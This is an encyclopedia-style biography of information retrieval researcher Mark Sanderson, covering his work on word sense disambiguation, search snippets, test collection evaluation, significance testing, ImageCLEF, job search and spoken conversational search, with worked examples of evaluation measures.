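# Mark Sanderson's career in information retrieval, from Glasgow and Sheffield to RMIT

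## Training at Glasgow and early research on word meaning and search summaries

Mark Sanderson is a computer scientist who works on information retrieval, the study of systems that find the documents, images or answers a person needs in a large collection. Web search engines are the best-known systems of this kind, and Sanderson's research concerns how they work and how to test them. He is Professor of Information Retrieval at RMIT University in Melbourne. The staff profile, RMIT University's *Mark Sanderson*, also gives his post as Dean of Research and Innovation for science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The career runs through four universities:

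- University of Glasgow, by 1990 until about 1997
- University of Massachusetts Amherst, 1998
- University of Sheffield, by August 1999
- RMIT University, by July 2011 to the present

These dates are approximate because the profile has no starting dates. They are based on the addresses and titles of Sanderson's papers, many listed in the *Sitemap* of his website, and for RMIT on the earliest supervised project in the profile.

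### Queries, ranking, precision and recall

A search begins with a query, the words a person gives the system. A document is relevant if it answers the need behind those words. A person usually decides whether it does, and that decision is called a relevance judgment. The system estimates relevance by giving every document a score, and the ranking is the list of documents from highest score to lowest.

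Retrieval systems in the 1990s commonly scored a document by adding up a weight for each query word, which was larger when the word was frequent in the document and rare in the rest of the collection. Sanderson's doctoral thesis, *Word sense disambiguation and information retrieval* (1996), gives an example. For the query "bank practice in Amsterdam or Rotterdam", a newswire story about a European Investment Bank bond scores 361 for "bank", 705 for "amsterdam" and 423 for "rotterdam". The story does not contain "practice", so its total is 1,489.

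Precision is the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that the system retrieves. Suppose a news archive holds 10 articles about John Major, the British prime minister of the early 1990s. A search for "major" returns 20 articles, of which 5 are about him. Precision is 5/20, or 25%, and recall is 5/10, or 50%. Returning more articles can raise recall and never lowers it, but it usually lowers precision, so researchers report both.

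### The News Retrieval Tool and the doctorate

Sanderson's earliest publications describe the News Retrieval Tool, the product of a six-month project between Glasgow University and the *Financial Times*. The newspaper's commercial search service, Profile, still used software from the 1960s, as did most such services. *NRT (News Retrieval Tool)* (Sanderson, 1990) describes the replacement being tested, in which a Macintosh communicated over a phone line with the Profile computer, which searched the newspaper's 1989 articles with new algorithms. *NRT* (Sanderson and van Rijsbergen, 1991) presents the work as part of a longer effort to escape the restrictions of manual indexing.

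Glasgow University's *User Manual* for the tool has a section on controlling relevance feedback, a technique also used in the later experiments. The reader marks some of the retrieved documents as relevant, and the system picks out words that are unusually common in those documents, adds them to the query and searches again. In an example from the thesis, a reader searching for "nuclear waste dumping" marks three articles, and the system picks out "billingham", the name of a possible British disposal site, which few readers would have thought to type. The word occurs in two of the three marked articles but in only 25 of the 20,000 in the collection.

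C. J. van Rijsbergen, the co-author of the 1991 paper, was a Glasgow professor who had written a standard textbook in the field. He became Sanderson's first doctoral supervisor, with Alison Cawsey as the second, and the British Library paid part of the cost. The title page of the thesis gives September 1996 as the submission date, and the entry *Mark Sanderson* in dblp, a computer science bibliography, also gives 1996. However, RMIT University and the Mathematics Genealogy Project's entry *Mark Andrew Sanderson* date the doctorate to 1997. Sanderson most likely submitted the thesis in 1996 and received the degree in 1997.

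He also contributed to the newsletter of the British Computer Society's information retrieval group. In IRSG Informer (1994), the new editor thanked him for three years of "serious and not-so-serious news and articles".

### Does ambiguity harm search?

The manager of an online news service complained to Sanderson that readers who typed the query "major" got some articles about the prime minister, John Major, but many more in which "major" was an adjective or a military rank. Most words have several senses, and the obvious remedy was a disambiguator, a program that uses the surrounding words to work out which sense the writer intended. The reasoning was that retrieval had to improve if a system indexed senses instead of words.

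In the first large trials, disambiguation did not significantly improve retrieval. In 1993 Ellen Voorhees built a disambiguator on WordNet, a thesaurus that groups words by meaning, and retrieval got worse on all five of the test collections she tried (fixed sets of documents, queries and relevance judgments). In the same year another researcher, Wallis, found no significant improvement with a dictionary-based method. Neither had reliable figures for how often the disambiguator was right, so nobody could tell whether ambiguity was harmless or the programs were bad at resolving it.

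In *Word Sense Disambiguation and Information Retrieval*, a paper for the 1994 SIGIR conference, Sanderson separated these two possibilities by introducing ambiguity artificially. He used pseudo-words, which David Yarowsky had invented for testing disambiguators. A pseudo-word replaces every occurrence of two or more randomly chosen words, so "banana" and "kalashnikov", for example, both become "banana/kalashnikov". The search system can no longer tell which word was originally there, but the experimenter knows and can restore the originals perfectly or with any chosen proportion of mistakes. A pseudo-word's size is the number of words it combines.

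The documents were 22,173 Reuters newswire stories. They came without queries, so Sanderson instead used the subject codes that people had assigned to them. He split the stories at random into two halves. For each code found in both halves, such as "crude", he applied relevance feedback to the stories with that code in the first half to produce a list of query words. The system then ran that query on the second half, where any story with the same code counted as relevant. This method had the advantage of letting him choose the query length, from one word to about thirty.

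To compare many runs he needed a single number for each. At ten levels of recall he combined precision *p* and recall *r* into the F-measure,

F = 2*pr* / (*p* + *r*),

and kept the highest of the ten values. In the paper's worked example, precision of about 0.40 at recall of 0.5 gives an F of 0.44, the best of that run. As a floor for comparison he built further queries from randomly chosen stories, which did far worse than those built from the codes.

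Pairing every word in the collection into size 2 pseudo-words made little difference to retrieval. Sanderson then tried sizes 3, 4, 5 and 10. Size 10 reduced the collection's vocabulary from around 40,000 distinct words to 4,000, but he still described performance as "remarkably resistant". The damage was greatest for queries of one or two words, such as the one-word query in the complaint about "major", and fell quickly as queries grew. Longer queries provide their own context. For example, a document that contains "mammal", "flying", "vampire" and "bat" is unlikely to be about sports equipment.

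In the second set of experiments, Sanderson started with size 5 pseudo-words and resolved them with a controlled rate of error. When 75% of the decisions were correct, retrieval was worse than with no disambiguation. At 90%, it was about the same, with a small gain for one- and two-word queries. He concluded that retrieval systems are "insensitive to ambiguity but very sensitive to erroneous disambiguation". A plausible reason is that an ambiguous word adds some bad matches, which other query words can push down the ranking, whereas a wrong decision about a word removes a good match altogether.

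### How the conclusion held up

Sanderson returned to the question in *Retrieving with good sense* (2000), a review of the field that contains much of the best evidence on both sides. Some of the supporting evidence does not depend on pseudo-words. In 1992 Robert Krovetz and Bruce Croft had checked by hand whether words in top-ranked documents carried the sense intended in the query, and found mismatches relatively uncommon. They also noticed that one sense of a word often dominates. In a collection of computing abstracts, 75.6% of query words either had a single sense or had a dominant sense that was the intended one, which left almost nothing for a disambiguator to resolve in those words.

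The accuracy requirement also looked hard to meet. Ng and Lee trained a program on 192,000 hand-tagged occurrences of 191 words and reached 63.7% accuracy, against 58.1% for always guessing the most common sense. Yarowsky had reported 92%, but on twelve words and with much broader categories of meaning. For his thesis, Sanderson built a disambiguator similar to Yarowsky's. Retrieval by senses was less effective than retrieval by plain words, except for one-word queries, where it was more effective. The pseudo-word experiments had suggested that short queries were the most likely to benefit, so this result is fairly good evidence that pseudo-words behave somewhat like real ambiguous words.

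Pairing words at random creates artificial ambiguity between unrelated meanings, whereas the senses of a real word are often related, as with the "crash" of a car and of a stock market. Sanderson acknowledged this difference in 1994 and said its significance was unclear. His 1994 results also came from a single collection, with automatically generated queries. He later tested three more collections, and in the review he wrote that disambiguation with an error rate above 20 to 30%, depending on the collection, could be no better than none at all, or worse. This threshold is more lenient than the 1994 Reuters result, in which a 10% error rate removed nearly all of the benefit.

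Gonzalo, Peñas and Verdejo, a group in Madrid, challenged the conclusion in *Lexical ambiguity and Information Retrieval revisited* (1999). Using text that people had disambiguated by hand, they concluded that disambiguation can help retrieval more than experiments with pseudo-words had suggested. The review describes an earlier experiment by the same group, with 177 documents and a written summary of each as the query. Indexing by plain words put the right document first for 48% of the queries. Indexing by WordNet's sets of synonyms did so for 62%, or 52.6% when the system kept every possible meaning of each word. So the synonyms alone account for part of the gain, and choosing the right meaning accounts for the rest. From these figures Sanderson guessed that an error rate of 40 to 50% might be tolerable in that setting. He attributed the difference from his own figure to the use of synonym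 sets and perhaps to the different measure of success.

Schütze and Pedersen had reported a 14% improvement in 1995 with a program that used no dictionary. It grouped the contexts in which a word occurred in the collection, so a tennis ball and a football counted as separate uses of "ball". They tested it on only 25 queries, and Sanderson doubted that ordinary users could choose between such groups. But he accepted the result as a success, and a surprising one, because the queries often ran to over 100 words.

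The 1994 paper's abstract states that ambiguity is a problem only when queries are very short, but the Madrid group and Schütze and Pedersen both found gains with longer ones. The Madrid queries averaged 22 words, and Schütze and Pedersen's were far longer. The paper's narrower claim, that an inaccurate disambiguator does more harm than good, is much better supported. The review added that very short documents, such as image captions, should suffer from ambiguity in the same way as short queries, since they also offer little context. Stokoe, Oakes and Tait (2003) returned to the subject at SIGIR in *Word sense disambiguation in information retrieval revisited*.

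### Summaries that depend on the query

The other well-known Glasgow study, *Advantages of Query Biased Summaries in Information Retrieval* (Tombros and Sanderson, 1998), tested extracts chosen to show how each document matched the query. Most people now know these as snippets. At the time, a typical system showed the title and first few sentences of each document it found, whatever the query, so readers often had to open a document to see why it was listed.

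Their program scored every sentence of a *Wall Street Journal* article. A sentence earned points for containing title words or clusters of words that were frequent in the article, and for being a heading or one of the first two sentences. The program then added a query score, the square of the number of query words in the sentence divided by the number of words in the query. Squaring favours sentences that contain several of the query words. With a four-word query, a sentence containing three of the words gets 9/4, or 2.25, and a sentence containing one gets 0.25. The top-scoring sentences formed the summary, which was limited to 15% of the article's length and a maximum of five sentences.

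Twenty people, mostly postgraduates on a computing conversion course, took part in two groups of ten. One group saw query-biased summaries and the other saw titles with opening sentences. Each person received five queries, each with a list of 50 documents, and had five minutes per query to mark as many relevant documents as possible. Existing relevance judgments from TREC, a series of American retrieval conferences, served as the answer key. Precision and recall here measure the readers' choices, not the search engine's. Recall is the share of the relevant documents a reader had looked at and correctly marked.

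When Tombros and Sanderson presented the work at a symposium, someone objected that the summaries contained more text than the opening sentences. They reran the opening-sentence condition with as many sentences as the summaries had.

| Measure | Query-biased summaries | Title and opening sentences | Opening sentences at equal length (rerun) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 65.6% | 49.76% | 48.01% |
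| Precision | 55.32% | 44.29% | 44.61% |
| Documents examined per query | 22.62 | 20 | 23.24 |
| Share of documents opened in full | 1.32% | 23.7% | 15.75% |
| Helpfulness (1 best, 5 worst) | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.3 |

The differences in recall and precision between the two original groups were statistically significant, and extra text did not narrow them. The claim about speed was less well supported. In the original comparison, readers with summaries got through 13% more documents, but the rerun group was slightly faster still. There is also reason to expect the accuracy figures to overstate the method's benefit, because TREC assessors counted a document as relevant if even a couple of its sentences were, and the program was built to find such sentences. Tombros and Sanderson noted this similarity themselves. The problem matters less for web search, where a reader may well want a page for one passage.

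Anastasios Tombros and Sanderson ran one of the first careful user experiments on query-biased summaries in a result list, and perhaps the first. RMIT University's statement that Sanderson was the first researcher to show the value of snippets is too strong. Tombros, the first author, did the work for a master's degree supervised by Sanderson and Phil Gray, according to the 1998 paper's acknowledgements. The paper also cites Miike and colleagues, who in 1994 had described a system that generated abstracts dynamically. Both they and Mani and Bloedorn (1997) had tried to test summaries by giving people a task, though Tombros and Sanderson considered their procedures limited.

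Schott, Silva and colleagues (2026) count the 1998 experiment among the foundational research on summaries of single results. Their paper, *AI Overviews in Academic Search*, studies a newer kind of result summary that an AI model writes from several documents at once. They also cite later studies with similar findings, including one from 2003 in which query-biased summaries reduced both the number of queries people issued and the time they took.

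### Massachusetts and the concept hierarchy

By the time the snippet paper appeared, Sanderson was at the Center for Intelligent Information Retrieval in Amherst, where he wrote much of the review on word senses. The main result of his stay was a paper with Croft, *Deriving concept hierarchies from text* (1999), published after he moved to Sheffield. They aimed to give readers an overview of a whole set of search results as a menu of topics, with general terms at the top and specific ones below. People build such schemes by hand for libraries, but Sanderson and Croft's program used only the documents themselves.

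The method depends on a rule they called subsumption. Term *x* subsumes term *y* if

P(*x*|*y*) ≥ 0.8 and P(*y*|*x*) < 1.

Term *x* subsumes term *y* when at least 80% of the documents that contain *y* also contain *x*, and some documents contain *x* without *y*. The broader term, *x*, then becomes the parent of *y* in the menu. The first version of the rule required 100%, but too many sensible pairs just missed it, so Sanderson and Croft settled on 80% by informal inspection. One of their searches was about poliomyelitis, and its menu places "Salk", the name of the inventor of a polio vaccine, under "polio". If 10 documents mentioned Salk, 9 of those also mentioned polio, and 100 mentioned polio in all, then 90% of the documents mentioning Salk would mention polio, but only 9% of those mentioning polio would mention Salk. "Polio" would therefore subsume "Salk" and not the reverse.

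For each query, the program took the 500 top-ranked documents, extracted about 2,400 words and phrases, compared every pair, and found around 200 in which one term subsumed the other. Ambiguity could have undermined this method, since a word with two meanings belongs in two places. Existing disambiguators were too inaccurate to help, so the program used only documents retrieved for a single query, in which a word is likely to keep one meaning.

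Eight people, two of them relatives of the authors, judged pairs of terms from 50 of these hierarchies without knowing that some pairs were random. They found 67% of the subsumption pairs interesting, against 51% of the random ones. They judged 48% of the subsumption pairs and 28% of the random ones to be both interesting and ordered from general to specific. The random pairs still had the more frequent term on top, and people often accepted the lower term as an aspect of the upper one, so word frequency alone accounts for a good part of the ordering. The menus also had visible mistakes. For example, "Fauci", the name of an AIDS researcher, appeared under "virus" when "AIDS" would have been the better place. Sanderson, by then at Sheffield, later described the method further with Dawn Lawrie of Massachusetts in *Building, Testing, and Applying Concept Hierarchies*.

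## Sheffield and the testing of search engines

Sanderson stayed at the University of Sheffield for about eleven years. He gave a Sheffield address on a conference paper of July 2010 and was at RMIT by July 2011, so he probably moved to Melbourne between those dates. RMIT University describes him as a faculty member of Sheffield's Information School but does not give his ranks or dates of promotion. Much of his research at Sheffield concerned how to test search engines and how much human judging a reliable test needs.

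### How a test collection is built

Test collections consist of fixed documents, queries and relevance judgments, which let researchers compare search systems on equal terms. Sanderson had been interested in these collections since his time at Glasgow, where he set up a web page to distribute them in 1994. *Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems* (Sanderson, 2010) is a book-length history of the method. It surveys 40 papers from the 2004 SIGIR conference, 28 of which used collections from TREC, the American retrieval conferences.

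Judging relevance is the hard part. For the Cranfield II collection of the 1960s, students checked all 1,400 documents against each of about 220 queries, roughly 300,000 pairs. A million documents and 50 queries would make 50 million pairs. In the 1970s, Karen Spärck Jones and C. J. van Rijsbergen, later Sanderson's doctoral supervisor, proposed a solution they called pooling, in which several different systems search for the same query and people judge only the documents those systems find.

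TREC began using pooling on a large scale in 1992. Its organisers sent out documents and 50 new queries a year, and each participating group returned up to 1,000 ranked documents per query. The organisers merged the top 100 from each system into a pool, and an assessor, usually the person who had written the query, judged the relevance of every document in it. Documents outside the pool counted as not relevant.

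Even so, the pools averaged 1,464 documents per query, or about 73,000 judgments a year. At two a minute, that took just over 75 working days. The documents and the participants' searches took little effort from TREC by comparison, so judging limited how large a collection could be.

Pools miss some relevant documents. When Donna Harman of TREC had assessors look at ranks 101 to 200, they found 11% more relevant documents in one year's sample and 21% more in the next year's collection. A test collection with these gaps can still serve its purpose, which is to put systems in the right order. Justin Zobel, an Australian researcher, removed the relevant documents that only one system had contributed and rescored that system as if it had never taken part. He repeated this for each system in turn and found that the order changed little.

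### Comparing two systems

Suppose systems A and B answer five queries and are scored by precision at ten, the share of the top ten results that are relevant.

| Query | System A | System B | Difference (B − A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | +0.1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | +0.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.3 |
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.10 |

B looks better, but it lost on one query and tied on another, and five different queries might have favoured A. A significance test asks how often chance alone would produce a mean difference at least this large if the two systems were really equally good. The commonest choice in this field, the paired t-test, divides the mean difference by a measure of its uncertainty:

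t = *d* / √(*s*² / *n*),

where *d* is the mean difference, *s*² is the variance of the differences and *n* is the number of queries. Here *s*² is 0.025, so t = 0.10 / √(0.025/5), or about 1.41. With five queries, t must exceed 2.78 to pass the conventional 5% threshold. A gap this large would arise by chance about 23% of the time, so the experiment has not shown that B is better. If the same pattern of differences held over 50 queries, t would be about 4.95 against a threshold of about 2.01, and the result would be clearly significant.

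### Cheaper judging

Pooling also requires many research groups with different systems, which few organisers can assemble. In *Forming test collections with no system pooling*, Sanderson and Joho (2004) tested three ways to build a test collection without them. One used relevance feedback on a single system. Another combined the results of several people's manual searches. The simplest had people judge the ranked output of one automatic search on one system. By the usual checks on the quality of relevance judgments, all three produced collections as good as TREC's.

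Researchers often check new relevance judgments by ranking the same systems with the old and new judgments and comparing the two orders. Kendall's tau measures how well the orders agree. It is the number of pairs of systems in the same order, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Ten systems make 45 pairs, so if two neighbours swap places, tau is (44 − 1)/45, or about 0.96. Many researchers treat two rankings as equivalent if tau is 0.9 or more. Sanderson and Ian Soboroff later warned against any fixed threshold, because tau tends to be higher when the systems' scores are widely spread.

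The possible time savings are large. In an earlier trial by Gordon Cormack and colleagues, people searched for relevant documents themselves and stopped when they could find no more. They produced judgments of similar quality to TREC's in just over 13 working days instead of 75. But feedback methods are awkward to run, because the choice of what to judge next depends on the judgments so far. Otero et al. (2021) proposed an alternative to the single-system feedback method partly to avoid this problem.

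Sanderson and Zobel (2005) asked in *Information retrieval system evaluation* how best to use a fixed amount of relevance judging. They used Zobel's method of splitting a collection's queries into two halves, one serving as the test and the other representing real use, and checking whether the system that performs better on the first half also does so on the second.

They compared precision at ten with mean average precision, then the standard measure at TREC. Average precision takes the precision at the rank of each relevant document, counts zero for any the system missed, and averages the results. If a query has three relevant documents and the system ranks two of them first and fourth and misses the other, the score is (1 + 0.5 + 0)/3, or 0.5. The measure therefore depends on knowing nearly all the relevant documents, which requires judging documents far down each system's ranking. Precision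 at ten needs judgments only on each system's top ten, which took 11 to 14% as much work. Average precision gave more stable results on the same set of queries, but precision at ten was more stable for the same amount of judging.

Sanderson and Zobel's results suggested that assessors might do better to judge a few documents for each of many queries. They estimated that the effort TREC spent judging 50 queries to depth 100 would cover between 357 and 454 queries at depth 10. Assessors would probably also find 1.7 to 3.6 times as many relevant documents, because these are concentrated near the top of the rankings. Sanderson and Zobel also found that with 25 or fewer queries, even a statistically significant difference between two systems did not reliably predict which would do better on new queries.

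Later work mostly supported the case for more queries. Ben Carterette and colleagues built a collection with 1,755 queries and found that 250 queries with 20 judgments each were the best use of effort. That is 5,000 judgments, compared with TREC's 73,000 a year. Ellen Voorhees objected that such collections might be less reusable, because they might give inaccurate results for systems built later. Carterette then found evidence that they were more reusable than people had thought.

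Sanderson's own history describes how far the work of judging relevance can be reduced. Soboroff and colleagues tried using no assessors, and instead treated as relevant a random selection of the documents that many systems had retrieved. This ranked the systems roughly correctly overall, but it placed the best ones in the middle or near the bottom because they had found relevant documents that the others missed. Rankings also depend on who judges relevance. Judgments by subject experts with different degrees of familiarity with a collection produced similar rankings, but those by non-experts produced a different ranking from those of the most knowledgeable group.

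### Do the scores match what users want?

All this effort is wasted if people do not benefit from the higher-scoring system, and several experiments suggested that they might not. In 2000 William Hersh and colleagues gave 24 searchers two systems whose scores on a test collection differed significantly, and the searchers did about equally well with both. Catherine Smith and Paul Kantor had 36 people use either a normal web search engine or a version whose results started at rank 300. The second group found relevant items just as successfully, apparently by issuing more queries.

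Sanderson, Paramita and colleagues suspected that people's ability to adapt was hiding real differences between systems. For *Do User Preferences and Evaluation Measures Line Up?* (2010), they therefore showed people two lists of ten results side by side and asked which was better for a stated need. The lists came from 19 sets of results that ten research groups had submitted to a TREC web search task. To make the test demanding, the researchers paired lists with equal numbers of relevant documents for the query as a whole. People judged the lists on the more specific needs behind the query, where the lists could still differ.

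They recruited 342 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. One comparison in five was a trap, in which one of the lists was for an entirely different query. They excluded the 46 people who failed a trap, leaving 296 people and 30 queries. The study cost just under $60.

The researchers compared the choices with four measures. Reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant result. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) counts all the relevant results but gives more credit to those near the top. Expected reciprocal rank also rewards relevant results near the top, and precision at ten ignores order within the ten. William Webber and a reading group in Melbourne found an error in the published tables, and the corrected version gives these rates of agreement:

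| Measure | Users agreed, all pairs | Users agreed, both lists with a relevant result |
|---|---|---|
| nDCG | 65% | 58% |
| Reciprocal rank | 67% | 62% |
| Precision at ten | 62% | 49% |
| Expected reciprocal rank | 66% | 61% |

These figures exclude pairs that a measure scored as equal. When users did not agree with nDCG, they either disagreed with it, in 27% of pairs, or were evenly split. The scores therefore predicted preferences, though far from perfectly. Agreement rose to 72% when one of the lists contained nothing relevant. When both contained something relevant, precision at ten was little better than chance, with 49% agreement and 42% disagreement.

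This weakens the case for precision at ten, which the 2005 study had recommended as worth the effort. A measure can take little effort and give stable results but still miss what people notice, such as whether the best result comes first. However, the choice of pairs probably made precision at ten look worse than it would in ordinary use, because the researchers had matched the lists on what it counts. Sirotkin (2011), in *Predicting User Preferences*, separately found that discounted cumulative gain predicted preferences better than plain precision or mean average precision.

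The 2010 study answers only part of the objection. It showed that people can recognise the better list when they see both, but outside an experiment they see only one. Sanderson and colleagues acknowledged that a preference for one list does not show that people are more satisfied or complete a task better. Their result is compatible with Smith and Kantor's finding that searchers make up for a poor system with extra effort.

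### Significance tests reconsidered

At RMIT, Sanderson again studied the reliability of test collections, working with Nicola Ferro of the University of Padua. Zobel's original experiment in 1998 had given reassuring results. In about 4,500 comparisons between systems, he found only seven in which one system was significantly better on half the queries and failed to win on the other half. But Zobel compared systems from many groups across a whole TREC track, whereas researchers more often compare versions of one system.

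Ferro and Sanderson (2022), in *How Do You Test a Test?*, examined the consistency of significance tests, using all the systems in a TREC track and then the systems from each of six participating groups. The t-test produced a substantial number of inconsistent results within single groups. Analysis of variance, which compares a whole set of systems at once, was very consistent across the track but inconsistent for some of the groups.

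One of their measures, called bias, estimates how often a significant result fails to recur on other queries. Suppose 30 pairs of systems differ significantly in the same direction on both halves of the queries, and 40 pairs differ significantly on only one half. Each half then has, on average, 30 + 20 = 50 significant results, of which 30 recur, so the bias is 1 − 30/50, or 40%. If journals and conferences prefer papers with significant improvements, they will publish many of the results that fail to recur.

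The trouble probably arises because versions of one system differ only slightly, so chance accounts for a larger share of the apparent wins. However, Voorhees and Chris Buckley had earlier found comparisons within a group more consistent than comparisons across a track, although they used a minimum difference in scores instead of a significance test.

Ferro and Sanderson (2024), in *Uncontextualized significance considered dangerous*, added the problem of multiple testing. A 5% threshold allows a 5% chance of a false positive in each comparison of equally good systems. Over *m* independent comparisons, the chance of at least one is

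1 − (1 − 0.05)^*m*.

Ten versions of a system make 45 pairs, which would give a 90% chance of at least one false positive if the comparisons were independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which here lowers it from 5% to about 0.1%. Ferro and Sanderson concluded that such corrections are critical, and that false positives are probably common in published experiments. They also wrote that earlier research on the reliability of test collections may be flawed because of the systems it compared. The 2022 paper had already found more chance results than researchers expected from Zobel's 1998 study and his 2005 study with Sanderson, so Sanderson was partly revising his own work.

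Researchers have been slow to adopt the advice. *Why Most Published Findings at SIGIR Are (Probably) False* (2025) reported that 40% of the SIGIR papers it checked used significance tests, but only 8% corrected for multiple testing. In a small sample from a related conference, fewer than half of the significant results would have remained significant after a Bonferroni correction. Researchers also disagree about which test to use, as Parapar, Losada and Barreiro (2021) noted in *Testing the Tests*.

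### ImageCLEF and the European projects

Sanderson also helped create test collections for others to use. In 2003 he and Paul Clough, then a research assistant at Sheffield, started ImageCLEF as part of CLEF, a European counterpart to TREC focused on searching across languages. Sanderson had led a British-funded project on the same problem, Eurovision, since 2002. The first ImageCLEF task was to find photographs by their captions when the query was in a different language from the captions. The captions had only a few words to match, so one bad translation could make a system miss the photograph. As in TREC, groups submitted ranked lists and the organisers scored them against relevance judgments. The *Sitemap* of Sanderson's website shows that Sheffield also entered the 2003 task.

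Later tasks needed other ways of scoring. The 2008 photo task used cluster recall, the share of a query's different meanings or aspects that the top results cover. If a query has four meanings and the first ten pictures cover three, the score is 75%. In the 2010 preference study, cluster recall matched users' preferences in 69% of pairs, about as often as more elaborate measures of variety. ImageCLEF still runs every year, and RMIT University credits it with more than 60 tasks and over 500 participating research groups.

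Much of the Sheffield work depended on European money, according to Sanderson's own list of projects. He led Sheffield's part of SPIRIT (2002–2005), in which six partners developed a search engine that took account of geography, such as the places named in a query or a web page. He coordinated another European project, Tripod, from 2007 to 2009. He also led Sheffield's part of TrebleCLEF, which published Sanderson and Braschler's *Best Practices for Test Collection Creation and Information Retrieval System Evaluation* (2009), a practical guide for people building their own test collections.

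## RMIT, the ADM+S centre, professional service and honours

At RMIT, Sanderson went from leading a research group to managing research across much of the university. According to his author profile on The Conversation, a news site where academics write for the public, one of his early posts at RMIT was discipline head of the Information Storage, Analysis and Retrieval group. He later directed one of RMIT's Enabling Capability Platforms. According to an undated profile by ADM+S, a national research centre on automated decision-making, he also headed the information retrieval group at the same time.

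The platforms gave companies and governments a single point of contact for research that drew on several disciplines. When an outside partner brought a problem, project leaders assembled a team from across the university. RMIT had eight platforms, according to *Information and Systems (Engineering) Enabling Capability Platform*, a brochure describing Sanderson's. His platform covered data and sensors, automation, energy and cyber security, so the job extended well beyond search engines. In one project, RMIT worked with a property compliance firm and a city council on a system to predict which buildings most needed repair. RMIT hoped the system would halve inspection times.

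By May 2024 Sanderson was Dean of Research and Innovation in the STEM College (Campbell, 2024, *Prof Mark Sanderson inducted into the 2024 SIGIR Academy*). The college includes schools of computing, engineering, science and health, and RMIT University's *People in the College* lists separate deans for them, so his role concerns research across the college, not the running of a school. His website still listed the post in September 2026, but its wording, "a Dean", leaves open whether anyone shares the title.

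The doctoral and master's projects that RMIT University lists under Sanderson's supervision show how his interests widened. Several from 2013 and 2014 concern social media, including whether people believe what they read on Twitter. From 2018, many concern recommender systems, which suggest items such as films or products without a query. Two larger projects, on job advertisements and on voice, extended his earlier research on queries and testing.

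### Job search with SEEK

Sanderson was one of the senior search researchers on a project in which RMIT and the University of Melbourne worked with SEEK, an Australian job-search company. Lawrence Cavedon of RMIT led the project. It was funded by a Linkage grant, which the Australian Research Council awards for university research with outside partners. The ARDC's grant record, *User-Adaptive Search and Evaluation for Complex Information-Seeking Tasks*, lists funding of $394,000 from June 2016 to June 2019. The technology news site iTnews, in *SEEK quadruples click-through rate with user analytics*, dated the start to 2015, which was probably the year of the award.

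The researchers began with records of what people did on the site. *Understanding User Behavior in Job and Talent Search* (Spina, Maistro and colleagues, 2017) was a first study of both job seekers and employers looking for staff. Mao, Spina and colleagues then examined how registered job seekers changed their behaviour over time. The job seekers usually submitted several queries, over sessions that could last days or weeks, and gradually used more filters and a narrower range of query words. Scoring each query separately with a test collection would miss most of this behaviour.

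Some searches failed because the job seeker and employer used different words, or because the query was too specific. The team's system, Seeksy, used text mining and users' past behaviour to amend such queries. It could treat "governess" and "nanny" as synonyms, for example, or shorten "training train driver" to "train driver". Salehi, Spina and colleagues (2018) presented the work at SIGIR in *A Living Lab Study of Query Amendment in Job Search*. A living lab is an experiment on the real users of a working service.

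SEEK compared searches with and without the technique. RMIT University reported in *Search engine improvements help people find dream job faster* that click-through rates rose fourfold and job applications sixfold. These gains applied only to certain common queries whose relevant results had been hard to find, a limit missing from the iTnews headline.

The effect on the whole site could have been small. If, to use invented figures, the difficult queries made up 2% of searches and their click-through rate rose from 5% to 20% while all other searches stayed at 40%, the overall rate would rise only from 39.3% to 39.6%. Neither RMIT nor iTnews gave the real rates or the number of queries. Still, an increase in applications is more direct evidence that users benefited than a better score on a test collection.

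### Searching by voice

The SEEK grant also partly funded a study of search without a screen. At the time, voice assistants could answer simple factual questions but could not reliably hold a longer conversation about a search. For *Towards a Model for Spoken Conversational Search*, Trippas, Spina and colleagues (2019) therefore recorded pairs of people, one of whom played the system.

The 26 participants worked in pairs. In each pair, a seeker read a short description of an information need and explained it in their own words to an intermediary, who had a computer with a search engine. They could not see each other's faces or screens and communicated only by voice. The recordings contained 1,044 turns, about 27 for each search task. Half the turns were nine words or shorter, but the longest, in which an intermediary read out a document, was 359 words.

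Johanne Trippas labelled what each person was doing in every turn, revising the labels as the work went on and discussing them with two co-authors. This produced 84 labels, almost all of which fell into eight categories, four about the search task and four about the conversation itself.

| Category | Level | Used by | What the speaker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information request | Task | Both | States or refines what to look for |
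| Results presentation | Task | Intermediary | Reads out, summarises or interprets results |
| Search assistance | Task | Both | Offers advice or asks for it |
| Search progression | Task | Seeker | Rejects results or says there is enough |
| Discourse management | Conversation | Both | Repeats, checks or confirms words |
| Grounding | Conversation | Seeker | Restates what they have understood |
| Navigation | Conversation | Seeker | Asks to open or move between pages |
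| Visibility of system status | Conversation | Both | Asks or explains what is happening |

In one exchange, a seeker asked which Australian state drank the most alcohol per person, and the intermediary asked whether the figures should be for 2016 or the most recent available. A conventional search engine would have returned results without asking. The study's model puts the search task at the centre and the conversation around it, because people would still need to check what they had heard if the task changed. Trippas and colleagues concluded that a voice system needs to manage both the task and the conversation, and sometimes take the initiative. They also suggested using grounding as relevance feedback, the technique from Sanderson's Glasgow experiments. A listener who restates a result shows the system what they took from it, without marking a document as relevant.

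To test the labels, a second person applied them to the whole dataset. Cohen's kappa measures how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance. If chance alone would give 20% agreement and the two people agreed 67% of the time, kappa would be about 0.59. That was the study's figure for individual labels, which counts as moderate agreement. For the broader categories it was 0.71, so these are the more dependable part of the scheme.

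Trippas also tried the labels on 666 turns from a similar Microsoft dataset. The labels covered 94% of what people said, but the rest needed 14 new ones, including labels for chatting and negotiating. The Microsoft participants could read their task aloud, which gave both people more to discuss. This second check was weaker than the first because the person who devised the labels also applied them.

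The study's main limitation is that both speakers were people. Someone talking to a machine may be less polite or not bother to restate what they have understood, and Trippas and colleagues planned further experiments to test this. Most of the participants were also students, and the study took place in a laboratory.

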